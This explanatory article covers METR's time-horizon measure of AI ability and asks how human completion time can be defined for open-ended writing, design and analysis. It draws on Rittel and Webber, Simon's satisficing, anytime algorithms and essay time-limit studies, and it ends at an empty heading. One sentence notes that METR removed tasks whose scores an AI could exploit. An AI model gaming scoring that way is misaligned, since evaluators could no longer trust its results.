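# Human completion time for writing, design and analysis that has no fixed endpoint

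## How AI ability came to be measured in human working time

A time horizon measures an AI system's ability by the length of task, in human working time, at which the system's predicted chance of success equals a stated figure, usually 50%. A system with a 50% time horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. A task's human time is the working time that researchers assign to it, either by timing people or by estimating.

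The measure developed in software engineering, where a computer can usually check whether work does what it should. Much paid work can't be checked this way. A report, design or analysis can nearly always be improved with another day's work, so the time it takes depends on how good it has to be. Whether a time horizon is meaningful for such work depends on how researchers calculate it.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the idea of describing AI ability in human working time. In 2023 Ngo described a "1-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who are given a month of working hours, about 167, for the task. Kwa and colleagues work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and their March 2025 paper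 turned the idea into a measurement. They wanted a unit that would apply to very different models. Benchmarks normally give a percentage of correct answers, and 60% on one has no fixed relation to 60% on another. Benchmarks also become outdated quickly, because a test that suits a model from 2019 is trivial for one from 2025, while a test that suits the newer model is far too hard for the older one. A scale of human working time, from seconds to hours, can cover both models.

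### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR's procedure starts with a suite of tasks, which numbered 170 in 2025. Most came from two existing collections. HCAST contributed 97 software tasks lasting between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench contributed seven machine learning research problems lasting eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps in a developer's day that take between one and 30 seconds, so that the scale would also cover early models. One of these, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds. Among the longer tasks, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only example files to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, with a thirtyfold improvement as the goal,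 takes eight hours.

METR then hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on the tasks. They have about five years of experience on average, get broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI systems, and are asked to work quickly. The 2025 paper uses more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR excludes the failed ones when calculating completion times. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable attempt and estimated the time themselves.

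When several people succeed at the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of the n times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. This keeps one slow attempt from dominating the result. In a note on the limits of the method, METR estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% longer.

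After that, AI agents attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. In 2025 each agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR scored every run as a success or a failure. Many tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. Others produce a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, so METR has to choose a threshold for success. For HCAST tasks it uses the target score that the human workers were also trying to reach.

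For RE-Bench, METR assigns every task a human time of eight hours and sets the threshold at the average score people reached in runs of seven to nine hours. HCAST times, by contrast, measure how long people took to reach a given score. Both kinds of task go into the same calculation.

Every task now has a human time, and every agent has a success rate on it. Success rates fall as human time rises, and they fall fairly regularly on a logarithmic time scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged over all models. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results. This success curve gives the agent's probability of success as a function of human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

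### The formula

A probability cannot rise above 1 or fall below 0, which makes it awkward to describe with a straight line. Log-odds get round this. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A 50% chance gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. An 80% chance gives odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39, and a 20% chance gives log-odds of −1.39. Log-odds can take any value, positive or negative, so a straight line will do:

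log-odds of success = a − b · log₂(human time)

With human time in hours, a is the log-odds of success on a one-hour task, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. The slope b is how much the log-odds drop each time human time doubles. The larger b is, the narrower the range of task lengths over which an agent goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing. The time horizon h is the human time at which the log-odds equal 0, so log₂(h) = a/b. Kwa and colleagues write the same relationship in terms of h, as the logistic function of (log h − log t) · β, where t is the task's human time and β is the slope.

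If an agent has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a is 0.6 × log₂(4), or 1.2. A one-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so its log-odds are 1.2, its odds are about 3.3 to 1, and the chance of success is 77%. An eight-hour task is one doubling above the horizon, so its log-odds are −0.6 and the chance of success is 35%.

| Human time of the task | Log-odds of success | Odds of success | Chance of success |
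|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.8 | 6.0 | 86% |
| 1 hour | 1.2 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 2 hours | 0.6 | 1.8 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −0.6 | 0.55 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |

The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. At 0.6 per doubling, this puts the 80% horizon about 2.3 doublings below the four-hour mark, at roughly 48 minutes, or a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.54 to 0.69 per doubling, so the agent in the example behaves much like the models of 2025.

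METR adapted this method from item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. An exam board normally estimates a question's difficulty from candidates' answers. METR uses human completion time instead, so the result is in hours. This assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, which is only roughly true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks.

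### Common misreadings

A four-hour horizon describes the length of the task for a person, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with running results, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The hours also refer to a single coherent piece of work, such as debugging a complex system where each repair exposes the next fault. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side.

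An employer also cannot safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon. The agent in the table fails almost a quarter of one-hour tasks. METR points out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and by the formula this agent would reach 98% only on tasks of under three minutes. That figure is an extrapolation, because the data constrain the curve well only near its middle. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of durations, with almost no faulty ones.

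Success also varies more between tasks of similar length than a smooth curve suggests. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% chance of success at the horizon therefore partly reflects differences between tasks.

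The comparison is with a person new to the project, closer to a freelancer or recent hire than to an experienced team member, who would often be faster. A horizon also applies only to the kind of task used to measure it, and a figure such as "four hours" given without context usually means four hours of self-contained software work. When METR applied the method to other kinds of work, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

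### The level and the trend in late 2026

In the 2025 paper, horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The horizon of the best available models had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The suite soon had too few tasks that newer models could not do. In January METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks and raised the number with human times of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, though people had been timed on only five of those 31. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the new suite and 165 days on the old one. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so part of the change reflects the choice of tasks.

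The enlarged suite soon neared its limit too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the same winter, described the suite as nearly saturated, and by May METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

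METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It adds tasks with far longer estimated human times and some that are more open-ended, on which models did worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

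If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of a little over three in a year. At the newer rate, doubling every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of ten. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month and got a central date of mid-2029. At the newer rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month in about seven and a half months.

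The doubling time of AI time horizons deserves more trust than the horizons themselves. Faisal notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, and an error that multiplied all of them by the same factor would do the same to every horizon but would not change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this kind of error by redoing METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another.

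### One task, one time

All of these calculations give each task a single human time and a single rule for success. This causes no problem for the data-conversion script, which is finished when it converts the files correctly. The choice of rule matters more for the trading program, which has a human time of eight hours for a thirtyfold speed-up. Had the goal been tenfold, the same engineers would presumably have finished sooner and AI agents would have succeeded more often, so the task would sit at a different point on the graph and the fitted curve would shift slightly. The task's designers did at least write the goal down, and a computer can measure whether a program has met it. A market analysis or the design of a building seldom comes with a numerical goal, so somebody has to decide what counts as success before the work can be placed on the curve, and that decision also determines how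 long the task takes.

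## What it means for work to have no endpoint

Work is open-ended if nothing about the output ever shows that it is finished and more effort could still improve it. A market analysis is open-ended because the analyst can always interview another customer or test another assumption, and no added sentence makes the analysis complete. METR's data-conversion script, by contrast, is complete once it converts the data correctly.

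The definition needs both conditions. Someone choosing lottery numbers can't tell whether the numbers are right, but thinking for longer won't help, so the task isn't open-ended. A programmer asked to stop a program from crashing could go on tidying the code after fixing the crash, but the job is already done. A rough test of whether work is open-ended is whether a worker who has handed in an acceptable result could use an extra week to meet the original request better. Even in open-ended work, extra time doesn't always help, and a writer can easily make a report worse by working on it for another day.

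### Planning problems

The best-known account of work with no endpoint comes from city planning. *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) calls social problems such as poverty and crime "wicked" and lists ten properties that set them apart from problems in mathematics or chess. One of these properties is that wicked problems have no stopping rule. A planner can't tell when the job is done, as someone solving an equation can, because working on a social problem keeps changing the planner's understanding of it, and there is no test for having understood it well enough. Planners stop for reasons outside the problem, such as running out of time, money or patience.

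Rittel and Webber also made a stronger claim, that policies on social problems "cannot be meaningfully correct or false", because people in a pluralistic society disagree about what is good. Wicked problems are open-ended, but a lot of open-ended work isn't wicked. Work can be open-ended without such disagreement, since everyone may agree which of two programs is faster while nobody knows when to stop speeding them up. Wicked problems are also hard to retry. A city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then cheaply remove it, whereas a logo designer can throw away a sketch.

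### Simon on structure

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI research, considered the question in terms of how computers solve problems. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists six features of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite test for any proposed solution, with a mechanical way to apply it. The other five concern whether the solver can represent the problem and its possible moves accurately, with a practical amount of computation. The first matters most here because a worker who has such a test knows when to stop.

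Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client gives the architect a budget and a number of rooms, and most other requirements come to mind only as the work proceeds. Thinking about the heating, for instance, reminds the architect that it should keep the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is −5 outside. Designing a heating system to meet that requirement is a fairly well-structured problem. The whole design can't be checked against a fixed list of requirements, because the list keeps growing. The finished design may also violate a requirement that the architect satisfied earlier and then forgot. In Simon's terms, the problem is well structured in the small and ill structured in the large, so an architect can finish many tasks in a week without finishing the design.

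Rittel and Webber treated wicked problems as a distinct class, but Simon thought there was no real boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Even chess falls in between, because a best move exists in principle but players can't compute it and have to rely on approximate judgments of the position. The definition of open-ended work therefore has to count only endpoints that somebody can recognize in practice.

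Simon also argued that problems become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. Two similar tasks in METR's suite, both described by Kwa and colleagues, support this. In one, engineers had to make the trading program thirty times faster. In the other, from RE-Bench, people had to make a model-training script run as fast as possible without changing its behavior. Only the first task has an endpoint. For the second, the researchers gave people eight hours and told them to get the best score they could.

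### Stopping at good enough

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed a theory of how people stop. He described a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. Although a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, Simon pointed out that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to answer the first before seeing the second. He also argued that if extra money matters less and less to the seller, simply dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a reasonable approximation.

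Simon used the term satisficing for setting a level of aspiration and taking the first option that meets it. In his Nobel lecture (1978), he compared it with the economist George Stigler's account of a person shopping for a used car, who keeps looking until the cost of further search equals the expected gain. Simon objected that people facing complex choices can't estimate those costs and gains, and satisficing doesn't require them to. He conceded that, in the long run, a person whose aspirations adapt to experience might choose about as well as Stigler's shopper.

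A writer who satisfices stops at the first draft that is good enough, just as a house seller accepts the first good enough offer, though the writer can also go back to an earlier draft. Satisficing therefore gives open-ended work a stopping point, but that point depends on the writer's standards, which change. Simon held that people's standards rise when good options are easy to find and fall when good options are scarce. METR also divides results into satisfactory and unsatisfactory when it converts a program's speed into success or failure, but researchers choose the level and keep it fixed.

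### Long, vague, hard to check or messy

It is easy to confuse open-endedness with other things that make work difficult to measure.

A task can take a long time and still have a fixed endpoint. Rewriting a long published proof so that a computer can check every step may take years, but the instructions are clear, the check is automatic, and the work ends when the computer accepts the last line. In January 2026, METR more than doubled the number of tasks in its suite that last eight hours or more. It also changed or removed tasks, mostly because they had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or scores that an AI could exploit, so the suite's criteria for success became, if anything, clearer.

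A vague request can still have an endpoint. In one run that Kwa and colleagues examined, OpenAI's GPT-4o had to find the tallest building in the world in 1972 and looked for the tallest one completed that year. The wording allows this mistake, but once the reader settles on a meaning, looking in a table finishes the job. Clear requests can also be open-ended. "Write the shortest program that prints the first hundred prime numbers" is hard to misunderstand, and a computer can count the characters. A programmer might produce a decent answer in 20 minutes, but there is no general method for proving that a program is the shortest possible, so the programmer will rarely know whether to keep trying.

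Whether a task has an endpoint is separate from how hard the result is to check. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature has finished once the number is on the chart, though an hour later nobody can check whether it was right. The shortest-program task has no endpoint, but anyone can check in a second whether a new version is an improvement.

**Messiness.** METR uses this word for a score from 0 to 16. Two contractors and a researcher labeled each HCAST and RE-Bench task for the presence or absence of 16 factors that the researchers expected to make real work harder than benchmark tasks. Twelve are mostly about the situation and what the worker has to do in it. They include limited resources, mistakes that the worker can't undo, surroundings that change by themselves, opponents who exploit errors, and coordination in real time. The remaining four concern how the work is judged, and these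 are the ones most easily mistaken for open-endedness:

| Factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not purely automatic scoring | A program alone can't score the result | A rule against reverse engineering that the scoring program doesn't check |
| Implicit generalizability required | An output could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring takes this into account | A small language model that is accurate but takes a minute to produce each piece of a word |
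| Non-explicit scoring description | The worker lacks information about the scoring that would affect how to do the work | Two goals that conflict, with no indication of how much each one counts |
| No provided verification mechanism | Checking the answer takes the worker real effort | Working out a hidden formula when each test of it is costly |

None of the 16 factors covers whether the work has an endpoint. A five-minute game of chess against a strong opponent is messy in several of METR's senses, since the opponent punishes errors and players can't take back moves, but it ends at checkmate or when a clock runs out. The shortest-program task can lack all four factors in the table.

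An experiment by Kwa and colleagues also separates the two. They took a task of finding one fact in a collection of research papers, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and made the question less specific about where to look. The time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, although the answer was the same and finding it still ended the task. OpenAI's o1 model succeeded more often on the messier version, in 50% of runs instead of 34%, because the original wording had led it to search for a name that didn't appear in the files. This is only one task, but it suggests that mess can affect people and AI systems differently.

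Open-ended work is often also messy. The average task in METR's data scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point was associated with a drop of about eight percentage points in models' success rate, relative to what the task's length would predict. That figure may be too high, since METR chose the factors in the score partly because it expected models to struggle with them. METR also notes that automatic scoring restricts the form an answer can take, which tends to make tasks less open-ended. Its tasks are therefore relatively low in both messiness and open-endedness, so it is hard to tell from the results how much each one matters.

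### Hard cases

If a computer can check proofs, the task of proving a theorem ends when a proof passes the check. Finding that proof may still require ideas from outside the original problem, which is why Simon hesitated to call even theorem proving well structured. Making the proof shorter or clearer is a separate task with no fixed endpoint.

A bug fix has an obvious endpoint, when the error stops, but the work of leaving the code in good condition doesn't really have one. Kwa and colleagues gave AI agents and contractors real faults from METR's own code, including a program that failed because a file or folder didn't exist. The people who maintain the code scored the repairs as they would in an ordinary review. A repair got 1 if they could accept it as it stood, 0.75 if they had only quibbles, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it was wrong and needed fundamental rework. A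 repair that stopped the error could therefore score less than 1. Maintainers also know when their organization wants a quick patch and when it wants a thorough repair.

**Making a program as fast as possible** is the clearest case of open-ended work that is easy to score. Speed has a limit in principle. In one RE-Bench task, the goal is to write fast code that computes running totals over 100 billion numbers, and the code at least has to read them all. The work would be over if an engineer could show that the program had reached the limit, but usually the engineer can tell only that the latest version is faster than the one before.

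A detailed brief for a logo can rule out colors and shapes, but many designs will satisfy it, and some will be better than others. After a few days, the designer may be making changes that no longer improve the design. The work is still open-ended, because a different idea might produce a better logo.

A systematic review gathers the research on a question by following a protocol written in advance. The protocol names the databases, the search terms and the rules for including a study, so the screening ends when the reviewers have assessed every record. They chose that endpoint when they wrote the protocol, and could have extended the screening by adding another database or searching in another language. The protocol leaves the interpretation of the results open-ended.

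A policy memo due at noon for a meeting has a deadline but no endpoint. The definition of an endpoint concerns the output, and nothing in the memo changes at noon to make it complete. If the meeting moved to Friday, the author would keep working on the memo, whereas a mathematician with a checked proof would gain nothing from the same extension.

### What ends open-ended work

A deadline usually comes from other people's plans, such as the date of a meeting, and can change while the request stays the same. A budget can change in the same way. Simon joked that an architect multiplies the client's budget by one and a half or two before accepting it as a constraint. The eight hours in RE-Bench were also a budget, and people would presumably have produced faster programs if they had been given 16.

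Acceptance by a client or superior can end the work too. Simon quotes a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. About 14 departments had conflicting requirements and settled on compromises at round-table conferences before sending the design to the Board for approval. A different Board might have sent it back. A client who turns down a logo because it could be better may well be right, and judges often disagree about such things. Clients can also reject work that has an endpoint, but they are mistaken if they reject a correct data-conversion script for not converting the files.

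Work may also stop because further gains are worth less than they cost. Suppose an analyst costs $1,000 a day, and another day on a funding memo would raise the expected value of the decision by 0.01%. For a $1 billion program, the extra day is worth $100,000, so the analyst should continue. For a $1 million grant, it is worth $100, so the analyst should stop. An analyst who cost $50 a day should continue even with the grant, although the request would be the same.

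## How quality grows with working time

How long a worker takes to reach a given standard depends on how fast the work improves. A quality curve shows the quality that a particular worker has reached on a particular task after each amount of working time. If an analyst's market report deserves 40 marks out of 100 after one day and 65 after two, those are two points on that analyst's curve for that report.

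### Anytime algorithms

Computer scientists have studied the same relationship in programs since the 1980s. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) considered a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. The objects come into view at irregular intervals, and the robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end of the belt. Analyzing an object's image for longer makes a correct classification more likely, but the time available varies. A program that needs four seconds to produce any answer is useless when the robot has three. Dean and Boddy therefore proposed what they called anytime algorithms, which can be stopped at any moment, always have an answer ready, and give better answers the longer they run.

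A performance profile is a graph of the quality of an algorithm's results against its running time. In a one-shot profile, the result is worth nothing until the program finishes, when it reaches its full value. In a linear profile, every second adds the same amount, sometimes up to a ceiling. In a profile with diminishing returns, results keep improving, but each extra second adds no more than the one before. The shape affects how to divide time between tasks. Dean and Boddy showed that when returns diminish, a robot should work on whichever task would gain most from another moment's thought. An analyst with three reports to write could follow the same rule, and would usually stop work on each one before it was as good as it could be.

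Boddy and Dean (1989), in *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, measured profiles for a simulated robot courier, which had to choose an order for its deliveries and plan a path to each stop. They couldn't predict how much a given amount of planning would help, so they ran the algorithms on randomly generated maps and averaged the results. Path planning saved travel time in direct proportion to the time spent on it, until the path was complete. Improving the order of the stops helped a lot at first and less later. Boddy and Dean also pointed out that one algorithm can have several profiles, one for each feature of the result that someone cares about. Likewise, a report's facts may stop improving after two days while its writing is still getting clearer.

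According to Zilberstein's (1996) survey, *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, anytime algorithms suit problems where computing the best possible answer is infeasible or not worthwhile. Most open-ended work fits that description, but how quality grows with working time is harder to measure in people than in programs. A researcher can run a program on the same problem for one second, then start afresh and run it for two, but someone who has written a report can't write it again as if for the first time.

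People also plan around deadlines. Computer scientists distinguish interruptible algorithms, which can be stopped without warning, from contract algorithms, which need to know their running time in advance. A student who expects an hour for an essay may spend ten minutes on an outline and have no conclusion after 40 minutes. If told at the start to finish in 40 minutes, the same student would probably hand in something better. A quality curve therefore measures something slightly different when researchers stop people unexpectedly than when they announce the limit, as most experiments with people do.

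### A worked example

Suppose that a judge marks a report from 0 to 100, and that a careful analyst's report has reached this quality after t hours:

Q(t) = 100(1 − e^(−0.25t))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The report improves at a rate of 25 points an hour at the very beginning, and the rate then falls in proportion to the distance left to 100. That distance halves every 2.8 hours. The time needed to reach a target q follows from rearranging the formula:

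t = −4 · ln(1 − q/100)

A quick analyst might start faster but have a lower ceiling, with a curve of 85(1 − e^(−0.5t)). The two analysts then need these times:

| Quality target | Careful analyst | Quick analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3.7 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 80 | 6.4 hours | 5.7 hours |
| 90 | 9.2 hours | never |
| 95 | 12.0 hours | never |

The time needed to complete the report depends on the target quality. The careful analyst needs 2.8 hours to raise the quality from 80 to 90, and another 2.8 hours to gain half as much, from 90 to 95. The quick analyst's quality levels off at 85, so they would never reach 90, however long they worked.

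The curves cross after 6.9 hours, when both reports are worth about 82. The quick analyst hands in the better report if the deadline is before then, and the careful analyst does if it is later. A manager who compared them on half-day assignments would rank them in the wrong order for a two-day assignment.

Small disagreements about quality also change the completion time more when the target is high. The careful analyst needs six minutes to gain a point around a quality of 60, but about 48 minutes around 95.

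These times don't depend on the scale used to score quality. If the judge marked the same drafts on a scale that spread the best ones further apart, the curve would change shape and might even become a straight line, but the analyst would still take 6.4 hours to produce the draft that used to score 80. Claims about diminishing returns do depend on the scale, because they assume that going from 60 to 70 is as big an improvement as going from 80 to 90.

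### Essays written under different time limits

To measure how quality changes with working time, researchers have to assign the time. If people choose it themselves, those who struggle may take longer and still hand in worse work, so quality could seem to fall with time even though everyone's work was improving. In *Time limits and speed of working in assessments*, a review for England's exam regulator, Holmes (2025) says the simplest and most direct way to measure the effect of time is to give a test to equivalent groups under different limits. Such comparisons are particularly important for essays. On a multiple-choice test, unanswered questions at the end suggest that candidates ran out of time, but essay writers in a hurry may just plan less or write less, and the finished essay doesn't show what they would have done with another 20 minutes.

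*Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test* (Powers and Fowles, 1997) studied 304 paid volunteers who had recently taken the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. Each volunteer wrote one essay in 40 minutes and another, on a different topic, in 60. Half of them had the shorter limit first. Two university teachers marked each essay from 1 to 6, for a combined score of 2 to 12. The 60-minute essays scored 0.9 points higher on average, or 0.43 standard deviations.

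The researchers also wanted to know whether slow writers would gain more from the extra time. They sorted the volunteers by asking how quickly they wrote compared with other students and how often they felt pressed for time in written tests. Combining the published averages for the four essay topics gives these scores:

| Writers' description of themselves | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
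| Slow | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Average | 7.1 | 8.1 |
| Fast | 8.3 | 9.0 |

All three groups improved and stayed in the same order, and the differences between their gains were small enough to be due to chance. But the groups would need very different amounts of time to reach a target score of 8. On average, the fast writers passed it within 40 minutes, the average-speed writers took about an hour, and the slow writers still hadn't reached it after an hour. Powers and Fowles caution that the people who called themselves fast may simply have been better writers.

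Writers may think they have enough time even when more would improve their essays. Among the volunteers who wrote fast, 90% thought 40 minutes was just enough or more than enough, yet the group scored 0.7 points higher with 60 minutes.

The groups' averages don't show whether extra time changed how individuals ranked. *Effects of Amount of Time Allowed on the Test of Written English* (Hale, 1992) compared essays that students of English as a second language wrote in 30 and 45 minutes. The extra 15 minutes raised scores by between a quarter and a third of a point on a six-point scale. The correlation between a student's scores under the two limits was nearly as high as the correlation between two essays written under the same limit. Students' rankings did change, but mostly for reasons that would have changed them even with the same limit, such as getting a topic that suited them. *Response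 time for English learners on large-scale writing assessments* (Welch, Dunbar and colleagues, 2025) reports a narrower gap between English learners and other pupils when tests have no time limit, but pupils in an untimed test can choose how long to work.

What improves with more time depends on the writer. Lee, Lim and Basse (2021), in *The Effect of Additional Time on the Quality of Argumentation*, had 32 adult learners of English each write one essay in 30 minutes and one in 45. The longer limit led to significantly higher scores, both overall and for the quality of the argument. The researchers then reviewed eight pairs of essays with the raters and found that, with more time, the weakest writers did better at answering the question, those in the middle supported their claims better, and the strongest dealt with more sides of the issue. The same gain in score may therefore reflect different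 improvements.

**How quickly the curve flattens** is harder to say. An experiment with two time limits gives two points, and a curve of almost any shape can pass through them. Results across experiments are also mixed. Knoch and Elder (2010) described earlier findings as conflicting in *Validity and fairness implications of varying time conditions on a diagnostic test*, their study of a university's decision to cut its writing test from 55 minutes to 30. Some of the studies that Powers and Fowles reviewed found higher scores with more time, and one found no effect. Law graduates scored higher on the essay part of California's bar exam when they had 90 minutes instead of 55, though the extra time made little difference to the multiple-choice part. But two studies from 1990 found small or insignificant differences even between essays written in class and those written at home over days or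 weeks.

*How long should a writing task be*, a study by the language-testing company Duolingo, compared a wider range of times than most, giving adults writing in a second language either five minutes or 20. Those given 20 minutes wrote twice as many words but scored only slightly higher. Duolingo sells a short test and so has an interest in this result, but the result fits the studies of essays written at home. The quality of an exam essay may really level off early. It's also possible that students given a week spend only an hour or two on the essay, or that a six-point scale is too coarse to register any improvement from the extra time. If the top mark stands for a thorough and insightful answer, a very good essay gets the same score as one that a magazine would publish.

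### More time for more ideas

Experiments on generating ideas can track the same person over time. In *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, Lucas and Nordgren (2015) gave 24 students ten minutes to think of original things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner. The students then predicted how many more ideas they would have in another ten minutes, and continued. They averaged 21.8 ideas in the first period and 15.0 in the second, compared with the 9.8 they had predicted. Independent raters scored the ideas' originality on a three-point scale, and the average rose slightly, from 1.76 to 1.88.

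The result held on other tasks. People who listed uses for a cardboard box had 12.8 ideas in the first four minutes and 7.9 in the next four, and the later ideas were again slightly more original. In the task closest to commercial design work, writing advertising slogans for a burger and fries, output fell from 7.8 to 5.5 slogans per period, while rated quality rose from 1.80 to 1.83. *The creative cliff illusion* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2020) reports eight more studies, which found that creativity held steady or rose during a session, although people expected it to decline.

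Whether these results show diminishing returns depends on what counts as quality, as it did for the courier robot. New ideas come more slowly in the second period, but they are more original on average. Someone designing a menu or a campaign may care only about the best idea. If every idea has the same chance of being the best, however late it comes, there is a 41% chance that the best one came from the second period, which supplied 15.0 of the students' 36.8 ideas. The chance is slightly higher if later ideas tend to be better. Under the equal-chance assumption, the 23rd idea has a 1 in 23 chance of beating all the earlier ones, and the 37th has a 1 in 37 chance. The best idea so far therefore improves more and more slowly, even though later ideas are as good as earlier ones.

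These periods lasted two to ten minutes. Kellogg Insight (2016), the research magazine of the business school where the experiments took place, noted that it was unclear whether the results would hold over hours, days or weeks.

### Steps, setbacks and new methods

A smooth curve is a convenient assumption, and it can fail in several ways.

Work may start slowly. An analyst who spends the first day reading has nothing to hand in that evening, so the quality curve stays near zero before it rises. People can also speed up with practice. Lucas and Nordgren gave some participants arithmetic word problems as a comparison with the creative tasks, and they solved an average of 4.3 in the first four minutes and 5.2 in the next four. When work speeds up like this, the curve gets steeper before it flattens, and a target in the steep part takes little longer to reach than a much lower one.

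Progress may also come all at once. Lucas and Nordgren describe a 1987 experiment in which people working on mathematics problems could tell when they were nearing a solution, while people working on insight problems had little idea until just before the answer came. The quality curve for an insight problem looks like a one-shot profile, except that nobody knows in advance when the jump will come.

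Averaging hides such jumps, so a smooth average doesn't show that any individual made smooth progress. Suppose that 100 people work on a puzzle, that the answer comes to each of them suddenly, after four hours on average, and that someone who is still stuck is no closer than at the start. The number who have solved it after t hours is then about 100(1 − e^(−0.25t)), which is the careful analyst's formula. After 3.7 hours, about 60 people have the answer and the other 40 have nothing, so nobody has work that is 60% good.

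**Overworking** lowers quality, as when a tired writer cuts the best paragraph. The evidence that tiredness lowers quality is thin, at least over short sessions. *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load* reports only weak evidence that ideas get worse toward the end of a session when people are under extra mental load. A worker who keeps every draft can avoid the loss by handing in the best one, provided they can recognize it, but this doesn't work for a watercolor or a live negotiation. When quality can fall, the time to reach a target has to mean the time until the work is first good enough. A worker who doesn't notice that moment may keep working and hand in work that is below the target at the deadline.

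**A new method** can improve a result after the current method has stopped helping. Boddy and Dean's courier could improve the order of its stops until the route was on average within 2% of the shortest possible, after which reordering could save almost nothing more. But the courier was still finding its way around obstacles as it met them, which took roughly three times as long as driving straight to each stop at full speed. Following a planned path took only about 1.07 times as long, so planning the paths could still save nearly two-thirds of the travel time.

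People often have to start again to use a better method. Suppose an engineer is speeding up a program, and the quality of the first version after t hours is 70(1 − e^(−0.5t)), which reaches 66.5 after six hours. The engineer then starts from scratch with an approach that follows 95(1 − e^(−0.4s)), where s is the number of hours since the restart. The new version is worse than the old one for the first three hours, so an observer would see no progress. It reaches 80 after 4.6 hours, which is 10.6 hours from the beginning. If the engineer had restarted after two hours, reaching 80 would have taken 6.6 hours in total. A curve fitted to the first six hours alone would level off at about 70, wrongly implying that this engineer could never reach 80. A flat stretch may show only that the worker's current method has reached its limit, so it isn't enough to establish that a target has no completion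 time.

### Curves for AI agents

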